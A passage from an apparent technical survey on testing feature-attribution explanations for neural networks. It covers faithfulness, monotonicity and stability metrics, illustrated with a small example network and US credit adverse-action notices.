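| Prediction gap on important features | Noise added to the top features | Size of the change, up or down | Average |
| Sufficiency | Only the selected features kept | Score should stay high | One comparison |
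| Insertion area | Top features restored step by step | Score should be high | Weighted average |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Noise added to all other features | Size of the change should be small | Average |

Small differences between faithfulness tests can reverse the result. In the attention example of the previous section, deleting the word "repaid" raised the refusal score by 0.17. An explanation that selects "repaid" therefore has a comprehensiveness of −0.17, which counts against it. The prediction gap ignores the sign, so it would count the same change in the explanation's favour.

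To show how far criteria can diverge, Shanklin and colleagues constructed a network with four on-off features that scores 20 when all are on. Removing them one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, each explanation selects its top two features:

| Explanation | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
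| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best on one of the three measures. The one that states every single-feature effect perfectly is worst on the other two, and its top two features alone produce only 1 of the 20 points. Switching a feature on never lowers the network's score, so the network isn't a strange one.

Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why tests might disagree: researchers might have rival concepts of faithfulness, share a concept but fill in its details differently, or measure the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue mainly for the second, and describe faithfulness as "incompletely specified". An explanation has to be accurate, but readers can't tell from a list of two features whether the network needed those features or whether they were enough on their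 own. Nor can readers tell from an attribution whether it is meant to predict exact changes or only to rank the features. The answers have to come from how people use the explanation.

The argument fits the worked example well, because A and B accurately answer different questions about x2 and x3. The argument is less convincing as proof that researchers share one concept, because Shanklin and colleagues included only criteria that compare the scores of a fixed network. They mention that someone could require an explanation to match the network's internal computation, but no criterion in their table tests that. Their framework also excludes tests that retrain the network, and by the same rule it would exclude weight randomisation.

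### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In American lending, the law specifies some of what an explanation must include. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons in an adverse action notice. According to the official interpretation that Shanklin and colleagues cite, the reasons must describe the "factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or use any particular method of choosing reasons.

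In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, said that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, and a 2026 rule changed other parts of Regulation B, but the duty remains.

Researchers at Wells Fargo developed the bank procedure that ranks notices by Shapley values. They group related features into factors, such as credit history, compare the applicant with an approved reference profile, and name the factors with the largest values. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to choosing the notice that scores best on a variant of faithfulness correlation, so the procedure implicitly tests faithfulness.

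The law gives some guidance, which favours a reference close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender refused instead of approving, and it should help people see where they fell short. One method in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people who only just passed. The bank's illustration used a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature, which is a more demanding standard than approval.

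The law gives much less guidance about interactions. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values divide the 4 points equally between the two interacting factors, as A does with x2 and x3, so each gets 2. A notice with two reasons therefore lists missed payments and enquiries, even though correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the credit-use figure were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

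Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone fails in a different case, when either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty. If both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. A lender could reduce the problem by also testing pairs of factors and looking for notices that omit a large joint effect, but it still wouldn't know which reason to print first.

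### Inputs outside the training data

The most common objection to removal tests is that the score may change only because the altered input is unlike the training data. Saifullah and colleagues faced this problem when choosing a baseline.

The bank's applicants always have equal values of x1 and x4, so adding the term 10·x4·(1 − x1) to the example network changes no real applicant's score, and the new network fits the data just as well. But removing x1 alone from (1, 1, 1, 1) now raises the score from 5 to 12. This is true of the network, and it matters if someone could submit such an application, but it isn't useful to a real applicant because no training case influenced it. *Back to the Baseline* cites the related argument that a network's response to unfamiliar inputs depends partly on its random starting weights, which users do not expect an explanation to reflect.

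Petsiuk and colleagues warned that restoring an oval patch of pixels on a plain background could lead a classifier to recognise a balloon, so they used a blurred background for the insertion test. For the deletion test they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

More recent experiments show how much the replacement matters. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* tested six variants of gradient-based heatmaps on a vision transformer for breast MRI. When black patches, whose values are far outside the normal range, replaced the important regions, the heatmaps had deletion areas of 0.346 to 0.358 and a random ranking scored 0.355, so the test could barely distinguish the heatmaps from noise. The paper then excluded patches from the transformer's attention calculation instead, so that no artificial values entered the network.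 The random ranking now scored 0.512 and the two best methods 0.336. The choice of replacement also changed which of those two came first. The classifier was right in only 57% of 116 test cases, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to a more accurate classifier, but the problem with black patches probably would.

In *Back to the Baseline*, the ranking of more than 15 attribution methods on a standard photograph classifier changed with the values used to replace removed pixels. The insertion ranking was much steadier, but this is misleading because insertion starts from an entirely artificial image, and explanations got 80% of their score while the images were still far from the training data. None of the common replacements both removed the information and kept the image realistic. The paper proposes generating an image that produces zero activation in the network's second-to-last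 layer. This improves the trade-off but has to be done separately for each network.

One answer to the objection is the remove-and-retrain test (ROAR). The tester removes the most important pixels from every training image, trains a new network with the same design, and measures how much accuracy drops. Because the new network is trained on the altered images, they are familiar to it. Comparing five methods at five levels of removal takes 25 training runs. Tomsett and colleagues left ROAR out of their study because of the computation it needs and because it can evaluate only a method as a whole, not a single explanation.

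Retraining also means that ROAR tests a different network from the one being explained. At the bank where x1 and x4 are always equal, a network trained without x1 would use x4 and lose no accuracy. ROAR would make x1 look unimportant, although the original network depended on it completely.

Another answer is to fill the gap with realistic values. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes a test called ROAD, which estimates the missing pixels and needs no retraining. ROAD's developers noticed that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. For example, a bird-shaped hole suggests a bird. The video study regenerates parts of the input and, as a control, removes the same number of elements at random. Realistic values can restore the information the tester meant to remove. At the example bank, the most realistic value of x1 for someone with x4 = 1 is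 1, so the score does not change and the test again fails to detect the network's use of x1.

A developer can also train the network to handle missing features. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this by masking random words during fine-tuning, the last stage of training. Without this step, the networks did worse on fully masked text than always guessing the most common class would, a clear sign that the input was unfamiliar to them. Networks trained with masking did about as well as possible without seeing the words, and they lost no accuracy on normal text. Training was unstable on two of the datasets, which better settings would probably fix.

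*F-Fidelity* (2024) also uses fine-tuning, and reports better assessments than earlier tests on several types of data. It leaves fine-tuning with little training data to future work, and an outside auditor may have none. An auditor who has training data is still testing a slightly different network from the deployed one, unless the developer deploys the fine-tuned version.

Masking is the best of these options for a developer who is still training the network, because the tested network and the deployed one are the same. An auditor with a finished transformer can exclude patches or words from attention. Otherwise, the practical option is to run the test with at least two replacements and compare each result with the result for a random ranking that uses the same replacement, since random removal also produces unfamiliar inputs.

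### How reliable the metrics are

Nobody can check a faithfulness metric directly on a large network, because the correct explanation is unknown. Tomsett and colleagues first tried simple networks whose correct explanations were known, but the results did not resemble those from more complex networks. They then tested the metrics for consistency, using methods that psychologists apply to questionnaires. An inconsistent metric cannot be trusted for individual cases, though consistency does not prove that a metric is right.

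Their network sorted small photographs into ten classes with 86% accuracy. They produced heatmaps for 10,000 test images with DeepSHAP, three other methods and the edge detector. They scored every heatmap with the single-pixel faithfulness correlation and with the area over the perturbation curve, removing either the most or the least important pixels first. They replaced each removed pixel with either the dataset's average colour or a random colour.

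One study tested whether each metric ranks explanation methods in the same order from image to image, using a statistic that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance agreement. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any metric was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easy to rank. For the faithfulness correlation, the value was as low as 0.04. The method with the best average score may therefore score worse than others on a particular image, which matters to a lender who has to give an individual applicant a single explanation.

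Different metrics also scored the same heatmaps inconsistently. The scores from the faithfulness correlation and from removing the most important pixels first had a correlation of 0.00 for DeepSHAP's heatmaps and at most 0.34 for any other method's. Even scores from the same metric, computed once with average colours and once with random colours, had correlations of only 0.58 to 0.77 across the four methods.

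Removing one pixel hardly affects most images, so the single-pixel test measures very small changes. The edge detector did well when the least important pixels were removed first because it gives low importance to flat areas of colour, and replacing those with an average colour removes little information. Tomsett and colleagues tested one network and presented their results as showing that metrics can be unreliable, without claiming that they always are.

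Later work has mostly confirmed the warning. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adopted two of the consistency checks to judge newer metrics. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which concluded that some fidelity metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". One proposed fix, a combined score, had ranked six attribution methods consistently, but the rankings were no longer fully consistent when *Back to the Baseline* tested it with more methods and replacements.

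Another source of unfairness between methods appears in the breast MRI study, where Grad-CAM's heatmaps depend on the class and attention rollout's do not. With attention masking, Grad-CAM had the better deletion area, 0.336 against rollout's 0.413. When *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the classes to remove this advantage, Grad-CAM's area rose to 0.475, worse than rollout's. An assessor who needs to explain one class should still prefer the class-specific map, but Grad-CAM's better score does not show that rollout traces information through the network less accurately.

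Akter et al. (*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, October 2026) described removal tests as complementary evidence because the results depend on which regions are removed, in what order, and what replaces them. Sarpong and Commey likewise recommend using several metrics and reporting where they disagree. Additional metrics help only if they are relevant to the decision.

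Tomsett and colleagues advise users to repeat the consistency checks on their own network and data. This takes almost no extra work once the assessor has scored every method on every input. If SHAP scores better than attention rollout on average but does so on only 55 of 100 loan applications, the average is a poor reason to trust SHAP's explanation of the next application.

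## Testing monotonicity

Monotonicity means that one quantity never falls when another rises. Papers on explanations use the word for several pairs of quantities. The table applies five such properties to the example network, f(x) = 3·x1 + 2·max(0, x2 + x3 − 1) + 0·x4, at (1, 1, 1, 1) with baseline (0, 0, 0, 0). The names in the first column are descriptive labels.

| Property | What must hold | A (3, 1, 1, 0) | B (3, 2, 2, 0) | C (0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0) |
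|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising score | Restoring features from least to most important never lowers the score | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Rank agreement | Features with larger attributions have larger effects | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Diminishing steps | Each feature, added from most to least important, changes the score at least as much as the next | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 or 1/3 |
| Monotone network | Raising an input never lowers the score | Does not apply; the network passes | Does not apply | Does not apply |
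| Consistency | If a feature contributes more in a changed network, its attribution does not fall | Holds | Can fail | Holds |

### Rising score

In the AI Explainability 360 test, let pk be the class probability after restoring the k features with the smallest positive attributions. An explanation passes when

p0 ≤ p1 ≤ p2 ≤ …

A restores x2, then x3, then x1, and the example network's score goes 0, 0, 2, 5. C restores x1, then x3, then x2, and the score goes 0, 3, 3, 5. Every other order also passes the test, because raising any of this network's inputs from 0 to 1 never lowers the score. The test therefore gives no evidence about the quality of A, B or C.

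The test is more useful when some features count against the class. Suppose the network subtracts x4 instead of ignoring it, and an explanation gives x4 a weight of 0.7 and the other features 0.1 each. Restoring x4 last lowers the score from 5 to 4, so the explanation correctly fails. The test can catch features that an explanation wrongly lists as support, and it takes little computation.

A correct explanation can also fail the test. If a network computes 3·x2·x3 − x2, the Shapley values at (1, 1) are 0.5 for x2 and 1.5 for x3. Both are positive, but restoring x2 first lowers the score from 0 to −1. Arya and colleagues expect the score to rise steadily only when the features contribute independently, and in a neural network they often don't.

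AIX360's *Metrics* documentation states that the function returns only True or False, so a fall of 0.001 counts the same as a fall of 0.5. The user also supplies the baseline, which can determine the result. With a baseline of 2 for every feature, the example network starts at 12 and its score falls whenever x1, x2 or x3 returns to 1. B and C would then fail, although the network and their weights are unchanged. An assessor who uses this test should report the baseline and the largest fall.

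The documentation describes adding each attribute and does not mention the restriction to positive ones. If the software includes negative attributions, a correct explanation can also fail because restoring a feature that counts against the class lowers the score.

### Rank agreement

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, start from the idea that a feature is important if the prediction would be imprecise without knowing its value. For each feature i, they hold the other features fixed, let xi vary over its possible values and average the resulting loss:

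ei = average of loss(f(x), f(x with a random value of xi))

Their monotonicity score is the Spearman rank correlation between the attribution sizes |φi| and these effects ei. The score is 1 when the two rankings are identical.

If each feature of the example network is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the loss is the squared error, the effects are (4.5, 2, 2, 0). The drops from removing one feature at a time, (3, 2, 2, 0), give the same ranking. A and B match this ranking exactly and score 1, while C ranks x2 above x1 and scores 0.5.

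This is a faithfulness test, and Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez present it as one. It differs from the single-feature faithfulness correlation mainly in using ranks and ignoring signs. Ranks suit a reader who only wants to know which features matter most, but they hide A's errors in the effects of x2 and x3. Because the test ignores signs, (−3, 1, 1, 0) also scores 1, even though −3 means that x1 counts against the class. A checklist that scores both this test and the faithfulness correlation counts nearly the same evidence twice.

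The assessor still has to decide which random values to use. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez allow values drawn independently of the other features, which is true to the model, or values that fit the other features, which is true to the data. At the bank where x1 and x4 are always equal, using values that fit makes the effect of not knowing x1 zero, because knowing that x4 is 1 reveals that x1 is 1. The effects become (0, 2, 2, 0), so A's score drops from 1 to 0 and C's rises from 0.5 to 0.71. Drawing the values independently avoids these changes.

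Visani, Stanzione and Garreau (2024), in *GLEAMS*, used this score on neural networks trained on three tabular datasets. They also trained models on only some of the features and checked how many of those features each explanation method ranked at the top. Partial dependence, which tracks the average prediction as one feature varies, scored well on rank agreement but recovered the fewest features:

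| Dataset | Rank agreement: partial dependence | Rank agreement: SHAP | Features recovered: partial dependence | Features recovered: SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.89 | 0.78 | 50% | 87% |
| House sales | 0.82 | 0.81 | 40% | 69% |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.66 | 0.71 | 40% | 80% |

Visani and colleagues explain the high agreement by the design of partial dependence, which measures much the same thing as the test.

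### Diminishing steps

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, released a software library called XAI-Bench with another definition. The test adds features from most to least important. Let δi be the change in the score when the next feature joins the top i. With D features there are D − 1 comparisons between neighbouring steps, and the score is the share of them in which

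|δi| ≥ |δi+1|

Under the definition in the paper's text, steps should not grow, but the printed formula reverses the inequality and so rewards growing steps. In the example network, A's order gives steps of 3, 0, 2 and 0, which pass two of the three comparisons under the text's definition and one under the printed formula. Reversing A's order gives steps of 0, 0, 2 and 3, which earn a perfect score under the printed formula, so the text must be the intended version.

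*BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024), a benchmark of explanation methods, repeats the reversed inequality. Its source code compares changes in the gap between the current score and the full score, so it does reward shrinking steps. However, the code starts the sequence with the baseline score instead of the first gap. On the example network's raw scores, this gives A 1/3 and C up to 2/3, so C, which ignores the network, can score higher than A. Running the software on a network this small takes minutes and would reveal the problem.

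Even in the correct version of the test, a low score can mean that the features interact. A fails one comparison because adding x2 has no effect, while adding x3 after it adds 2 points. Every order fails at least one comparison, so the best possible score for this network is 2/3. Half of all orders score 2/3, and a random order averages 1/2. C scores 2/3 if the assessor breaks its tie by adding x1 before x3, and 1/3 otherwise. The assessor should therefore compare a low score with the scores for random orders before blaming the explanation.

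Liu and colleagues recommend the monotonicity test when the user cares about the cumulative effect of adding features, and their faithfulness metric when the user cares about the effects of changing single features. A developer deciding how many features to show on a dashboard cares about the cumulative effect. Their library fills in missing features with values that fit the features that are present, which raises the same problem with correlated features as before. The library uses synthetic data so that it can calculate those values exactly.

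Benchmark results give little reason to rely on the monotonicity score alone. Sithakoul and colleagues tested explanation methods on neural networks that predicted numerical values from a dataset on diamonds, not on classifiers. DeepLIFT scored 0.975 for monotonicity, the plain gradient 0.875 and SHAP 0.825. For faithfulness correlation, SHAP scored highest of six methods, at 0.88, and the gradient scored by far the lowest, at 0.30.

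The differences in monotonicity are also smaller than they look. The code averages the scores over all the test cases before comparing steps, so the dataset's nine features give only eight comparisons per run. Over five runs, scores of 0.975 and 0.825 correspond to 39 and 33 successes out of 40.

### Networks that never fall when an input rises

A lender's rule that the refusal score must not fall as missed payments rise can be stated exactly. The network is monotone non-decreasing in feature xi if, for any two values a ≤ b and any values of the other features,

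f(x1, …, a, …, xd) ≤ f(x1, …, b, …, xd)

This definition doesn't involve attributions, so a network can pass the test even if every explanation of it is wrong. The result therefore belongs in the part of the checklist that describes the network.

The simplest way to build monotonicity into a network is to allow only non-negative weights and monotone activation functions, as *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) describes. The example network has this form, and its activation function is max(0, …), known as ReLU, the usual choice in modern networks.

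A ReLU network with non-negative weights can produce only convex functions, whose slope never decreases. It therefore cannot represent a risk that rises steeply with the first few missed payments and only slightly with later ones. Older designs used activations that level off at both ends, but these are harder to train and limit how high the score can go.

Sartor and colleagues proved that a network of four layers with non-positive weights and ordinary ReLU can approximate any monotone function. A negative weight reverses the function's direction and a second one restores it, but the ReLU between them lets the curve flatten instead of steepening. For example, 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises with x until it reaches 1 and then stays flat.

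*Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) guarantees monotonicity in networks that learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. Users can inspect the curves, and the networks perform competitively with other monotone networks.

A developer can instead penalize the network during training whenever its score moves the wrong way. This is easier but doesn't guarantee monotonicity, since the penalty usually applies only at the training examples. In *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, Tan (2026) compared the approaches on synthetic histories of credit exposure. Networks trained with penalties still violated monotonicity, while the network with a built-in guarantee never did, even when dropout randomly switched off some of its units to estimate uncertainty.

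For a network that already exists, an auditor can raise and lower one feature by a small amount h at many inputs and count how often the score moves the wrong way. Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, calls this the violation rate and leaves out inputs where the score barely changes:

violation rate = share of counted inputs where f(x + h) − f(x − h) has the wrong sign

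Sampling can miss violations. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) treats the search for a violation as an optimisation problem, which standard solvers can handle for ReLU networks because these are piecewise linear. If the solver proves that no violation exists, the network is monotone everywhere. Sartor and colleagues warn that this can take a prohibitive amount of computation. Kriuk points out that preprocessing can break monotonicity even when the model itself is monotone, so the auditor should run any check from the raw application to the final score.

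### When an accurate network should fail

Requiring monotonicity makes sense only if the expected direction is right. Both very low and very high blood pressure are dangerous, so a network that predicts medical risk should fail a test that requires risk to rise steadily with pressure. The direction can also depend on the network's other features, as with the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk.

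Kriuk offers a way to test whether the expected direction of a feature's effect is correct. If a model doesn't use a feature, changing that feature can't move the output the wrong way, so the model satisfies the monotonicity rule. With ideal training, enforcing the rule therefore can't reduce accuracy more than dropping the feature would. If it reduces accuracy nearly as much, the model has gained little from using the feature in the prescribed direction, which is evidence that the direction is wrong.

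Kriuk tested monotonicity constraints on wildfire severity with boosted decision trees, not neural networks. Without a constraint, the model's predictions moved against the textbook direction for the weather variables about 48% of the time, close to chance. Enforcing the textbook directions reduced accuracy by 37% as much as dropping the weather variables did when the model also had each fire's coordinates, and by 82% as much when it did not. Including the coordinates therefore made a doubtful assumption look less harmful to accuracy. A team that tests its own assumption this way should repeat the comparison without features that could substitute for the constrained one.

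A lender may insist on monotonicity even if violating it would improve accuracy. Tan takes this position for risk scores and calls it a normative commitment, not a regulatory mandate. Under such a rule, an applicant with one more missed payment should not get a better score than an otherwise identical applicant, whatever the pattern in the historical data. The checklist should record whether the expected direction is a rule of this kind or an assumption about the world, because only an assumption can be refuted by data.

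### Whether attributions follow the network

Even if a network is monotone, an explanation of it may give a feature less credit as its value rises. Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, discusses a requirement called demand individual monotonicity, under which raising a feature of a monotone model must not lower that feature's attribution. Shapley values with a fixed baseline always meet it, but integrated gradients, the method that GradientSHAP estimates when it has one baseline, can break it. Chen's counterexample is the function x1·x2/(x1 + x2) with a baseline of zeros:

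| Input | Score | Shapley value of x1 | Integrated gradient of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (3, 1) | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |

If x1 were missed payments, an applicant who missed two more would be told that missed payments now mattered less.

Shapley values have a different weakness when one kind of event should always count for more than another. For example, lenders treat a payment more than two months late as worse than one that is one to two months late. *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?* (2023) adds that recent late payments should count for more than old ones, so that people have a chance to improve.

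One example is the risk score min(0.3, 0.2·x1 + 0.1·x2), where x1 is the number of very late payments and x2 the number of less late ones. For six very late payments and one less late one, the Shapley values are 0.25 for x1 and 0.05 for x2. Each very late payment therefore gets about 0.04 and the less late one gets 0.05, although the score weights very late payments more heavily. Integrated gradients ranks them correctly, with about 0.046 for each very late payment and 0.023 for the less late one. Chen therefore prefers Shapley values when the only requirement concerns single features, and integrated gradients when a model must also respect this kind of ranking between features.

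Consistency, one of the properties that Lundberg and Lee used to derive SHAP, compares two networks on the same input. Let v(S) be the score of the old network with only the features in S present, and v′(S) that of the new one. If

v′(S ∪ {i}) − v′(S) ≥ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

for every set S without feature i, then the attribution of i must not be lower in the new network. Game theorists call this property strong monotonicity, and Lundberg and Lee trace their uniqueness result to a 1985 theorem by Young that uses a similar axiom.

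Suppose retraining changes the second term of the example network to min(3, 4·max(0, x2 + x3 − 1)). Together, x2 and x3 now add 3 points instead of 2, and each still adds nothing alone, so the Shapley value of each rises from 1 to 1.5. But the new term is flat at (1, 1, 1, 1), so the gradient for each falls from 2 to 0, and B violates consistency. C satisfies consistency only because C never changes, so a consistency test cannot replace a faithfulness test.

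Exact Shapley values are always consistent if the assessor uses the same baseline for both networks. Testing is therefore mainly useful for estimated Shapley values and other attribution methods, when a developer wants to know whether an update made the network rely more on a suspicious feature. With many features, the assessor cannot check the condition for every set S. They can instead choose a change that is guaranteed to meet it, such as adding a known positive multiple of x1 to the score, and see whether the attribution of x1 falls.

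## Testing stability

An explanation can change when the input changes slightly, or when someone reruns the explanation method or retrains the network. Papers use "stability" for all three cases, but the remedies differ. If a lender's software gives different reasons each time it runs on the same file, drawing more samples may solve the problem, but it will not help if the network itself treats two nearly identical applicants differently.

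Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024), in *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, use "robustness" to describe another property, whether a method is equally faithful on every input. They corrupted the 15% of each time series that DeepSHAP ranked highest. The network's normalized score fell by 0.66 on average, but hardly fell for some series. The test belongs under faithfulness because it does not measure whether explanations change.

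### Small changes to the input

Let φ(x) be the explanation at input x, and let ‖·‖ be the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Maximum sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed alongside infidelity, is the largest change in the explanation within a distance r of the input:

max of ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

Average sensitivity takes the average over a sample of such changes instead. The local Lipschitz estimate, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used, divides by the size of the input change:

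max of ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

Low values are good on all three measures.

In the example network, f(x) = 3·x1 + 2·max(0, x2 + x3 − 1) + 0·x4, lowering x2 from 1 to 0.9 changes A from (3, 1, 1, 0) to (3, 0.9, 0.9, 0). The explanation changes by 0.141 and the input by 0.1, so the ratio is 1.41. Lowering x1 by 0.1 gives a ratio of 3, the highest for A at this input, because A's attribution for x1 is 3·x1. C is the same at every input. B stays at (3, 2, 2, 0) in both cases and changes only when x2 + x3 falls to 1, where it jumps to (3, 0, 0, 0).

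| Measure at (1, 1, 1, 1) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum sensitivity, r = 0.1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum sensitivity, r = 0.8 | 2.40 | 2.83 | 0 |
| Average sensitivity, lowering one feature at a time by 0.8 | 1.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate, r = 0.1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate, r = 0.8 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

B is more stable than A for small changes and less stable for large ones. The average does not reflect B's jump because lowering x2 or x3 alone by 0.8 does not trigger it. C has a perfect score in every row, so a stability score should count only after the explanation has passed the faithfulness gate.

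The type of change matters as much as its size. Random noise suits images, but it doesn't suit data such as the number of missed payments, which can't change by 0.1. For such data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest comparing each case only with similar real cases. In one of their comparisons, two people in a dataset on reoffending differed only in their recorded race. A self-explaining network trained with the stability penalty gave more consistent explanations for the two people than one trained without it. This version of the test is close to what a lender needs, but it gives no result for an applicant who resembles nobody else in the data.

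A worst-case measure also depends on how thoroughly the tester searches. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 evaluations per search for most methods but only 40 for LIME, which was slower, so LIME's worst case may be underestimated. They also computed each LIME and SHAP explanation from only 100 samples, so some of the measured change may be sampling noise. In the example network, two GradientSHAP runs on the same input, with ten random draws per explanation, would typically differ by about 0.6. With an input change of 0.1, this noise alone would give a ratio of about 6, whereas the exact values give at most 3. The tester should therefore measure the variation between runs first, or use the same random draws for both inputs.

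### Change relative to the network's behaviour

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, objected that these measures assume the network behaves alike on similar inputs. They proposed three alternatives, all with the same numerator, which is the proportional change in each attribution:

‖(φ(x′) − φ(x)) / φ(x)‖

Relative input stability divides by the proportional change in the input, relative representation stability by the proportional change in a hidden layer's values, and relative output stability by the change in the logits. Each measure takes the worst case over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. Despite the names, high values mean instability.

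Measuring changes as proportions can alter which input change looks worst. For A, lowering x1 by 0.1 gave a Lipschitz ratio of 3, compared with 1.41 for x2. Relative input stability reverses the order, with values of 1 for x1 and 1.41 for x2. These calculations leave out x4 because its attribution is zero and the formula would divide by it. An assessor has to decide how to handle features with zero attribution, which are common in sparse explanations.

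Requiring the same predicted class is a weak condition. At the bank that refuses anyone who scores 2.5 or more, an applicant's score could fall from 5 to 2.6 without changing the class. Relative output stability therefore permits a larger change in the explanation when the score changes more.

### Fragile explanations

Early experiments showed that a network's explanation can change while its prediction does not. Ghorbani and colleagues called an explanation fragile if someone could construct an input that looks the same to a person and gets the same prediction but a substantially different explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola showed that a milder change, ordinary random noise added to an image of a digit, was enough to change the explanation.

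Agarwal and colleagues tested six explanation methods and a random control on small neural networks trained on three tabular datasets. They made 50 slightly altered copies of each of 100 test cases. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, was the most stable relative to the network's hidden layer and output, by 12.7% on average. Averaging would make B's jump in the example network more gradual, but the result would describe a neighbourhood of inputs instead of the exact input.

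### Running the method again

KernelSHAP and LIME both use random samples, so they can give a different answer each time. In the example of the bank whose applicants always have x1 equal to x4, the exact marginal Shapley values for (1, 1, 1, 1) are (1.5, 0.75, 0.75, 0) when the baseline is all applicants. If the software instead draws 100 applicants at random as the baseline, one run might give (1.5, 0.82, 0.68, 0) and the next (1.5, 0.68, 0.82, 0).

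The two lists have an ordinary correlation of 0.98 and a rank correlation of 0.8. An applicant who receives two reasons would see x1 and x2 after one run and x1 and x3 after the other. The exact values of x2 and x3 are equal, so which one ranks second in a run is random.

Hwang and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. They ran KernelSHAP five times on each case, drawing 100 new baseline rows each time. In one example from German credit data, a transformer for tabular data predicted a bad credit risk with high confidence. The top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, but savings, checking account status and credit history in another.

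On the larger credit dataset with ten features, even the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. On German Credit and a small diabetes dataset, the same feature ranked first in 96% to 97% of runs.

To judge whether disagreement was large, Hwang and colleagues compared it with the disagreement between randomly generated explanations. The distance between attribution lists exceeded this reference in almost none of the comparisons. For the top three features they used the Jaccard distance:

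1 − (features on both lists) / (features on either list)

This exceeded its reference in 49% of comparisons for the transformer on the larger credit dataset. A lender who reports only the distance between attributions could therefore call the method stable even when applicants receive different reasons.

For several models on that dataset, explanations were less stable for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. One likely reason is that several attributions were small and close together, so slight fluctuations changed their order.

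Using more baseline rows should improve stability. Hwang and colleagues cite an earlier study that found greater stability as the number rose from 100 to 1,000, though this required more computation. Using cluster averages instead of randomly drawn rows made the runs agree much better but moved the explanations away from those computed with all the training data. For a decision tree, not a neural network, 89% of comparisons between the cluster-based and full-data explanations exceeded the reference for the top three features, compared with only 6% for randomly drawn rows.

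Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, propose a way to decide how many features to report. They run the explainer 50 times on an input and estimate the distribution of each feature's attribution. They then find the longest list of top features in which every pair of distributions is clearly separated. If the list has k features, the explainer is k-stable for that input.

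The stability tests covered random forests, decision trees, support vector machines and logistic regression, but not neural networks. On random forests, SHAP's k was at least as large as LIME's in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset, while LIME's was at least as large as SHAP's in 0% to 36%. On two datasets, SHAP had enough samples to give almost identical values every time, so its lead may shrink with more features or fewer samples.

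The definition does not compare the last feature on the list with the first one left out. In the bank example, x1 is clearly separated from both x2 and x3, so the explanation is 2-stable even though chance determines which feature comes second. An assessor reporting k features should also check that the kth is separated from the next.

Variation between runs can also warn that the explanation for a single case may be unreliable. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* describes a system that withholds a prediction when its explanation is poor, with stability as one of the tests. Its experiments used linear support vector machines, not neural networks, and counted the least stable 10% of explanations as unstable. This rule rejects 10% of explanations however stable the method is, so a lender would need a fixed limit, such as the same top two reasons in at least 19 of 20 runs.

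### Retraining the network

Two networks can be equally accurate for different reasons, like the bank's original network and the version with 3·x4 in place of 3·x1. With a baseline of zeros, their Shapley values for (1, 1, 1, 1) are (3, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 3). A common measure of agreement is

top-k overlap = (features in both top-k lists) / k

The overlap is 0 for the top feature but 2/3 for the top three. As k grows, the score becomes less sensitive to a change in the main reason.

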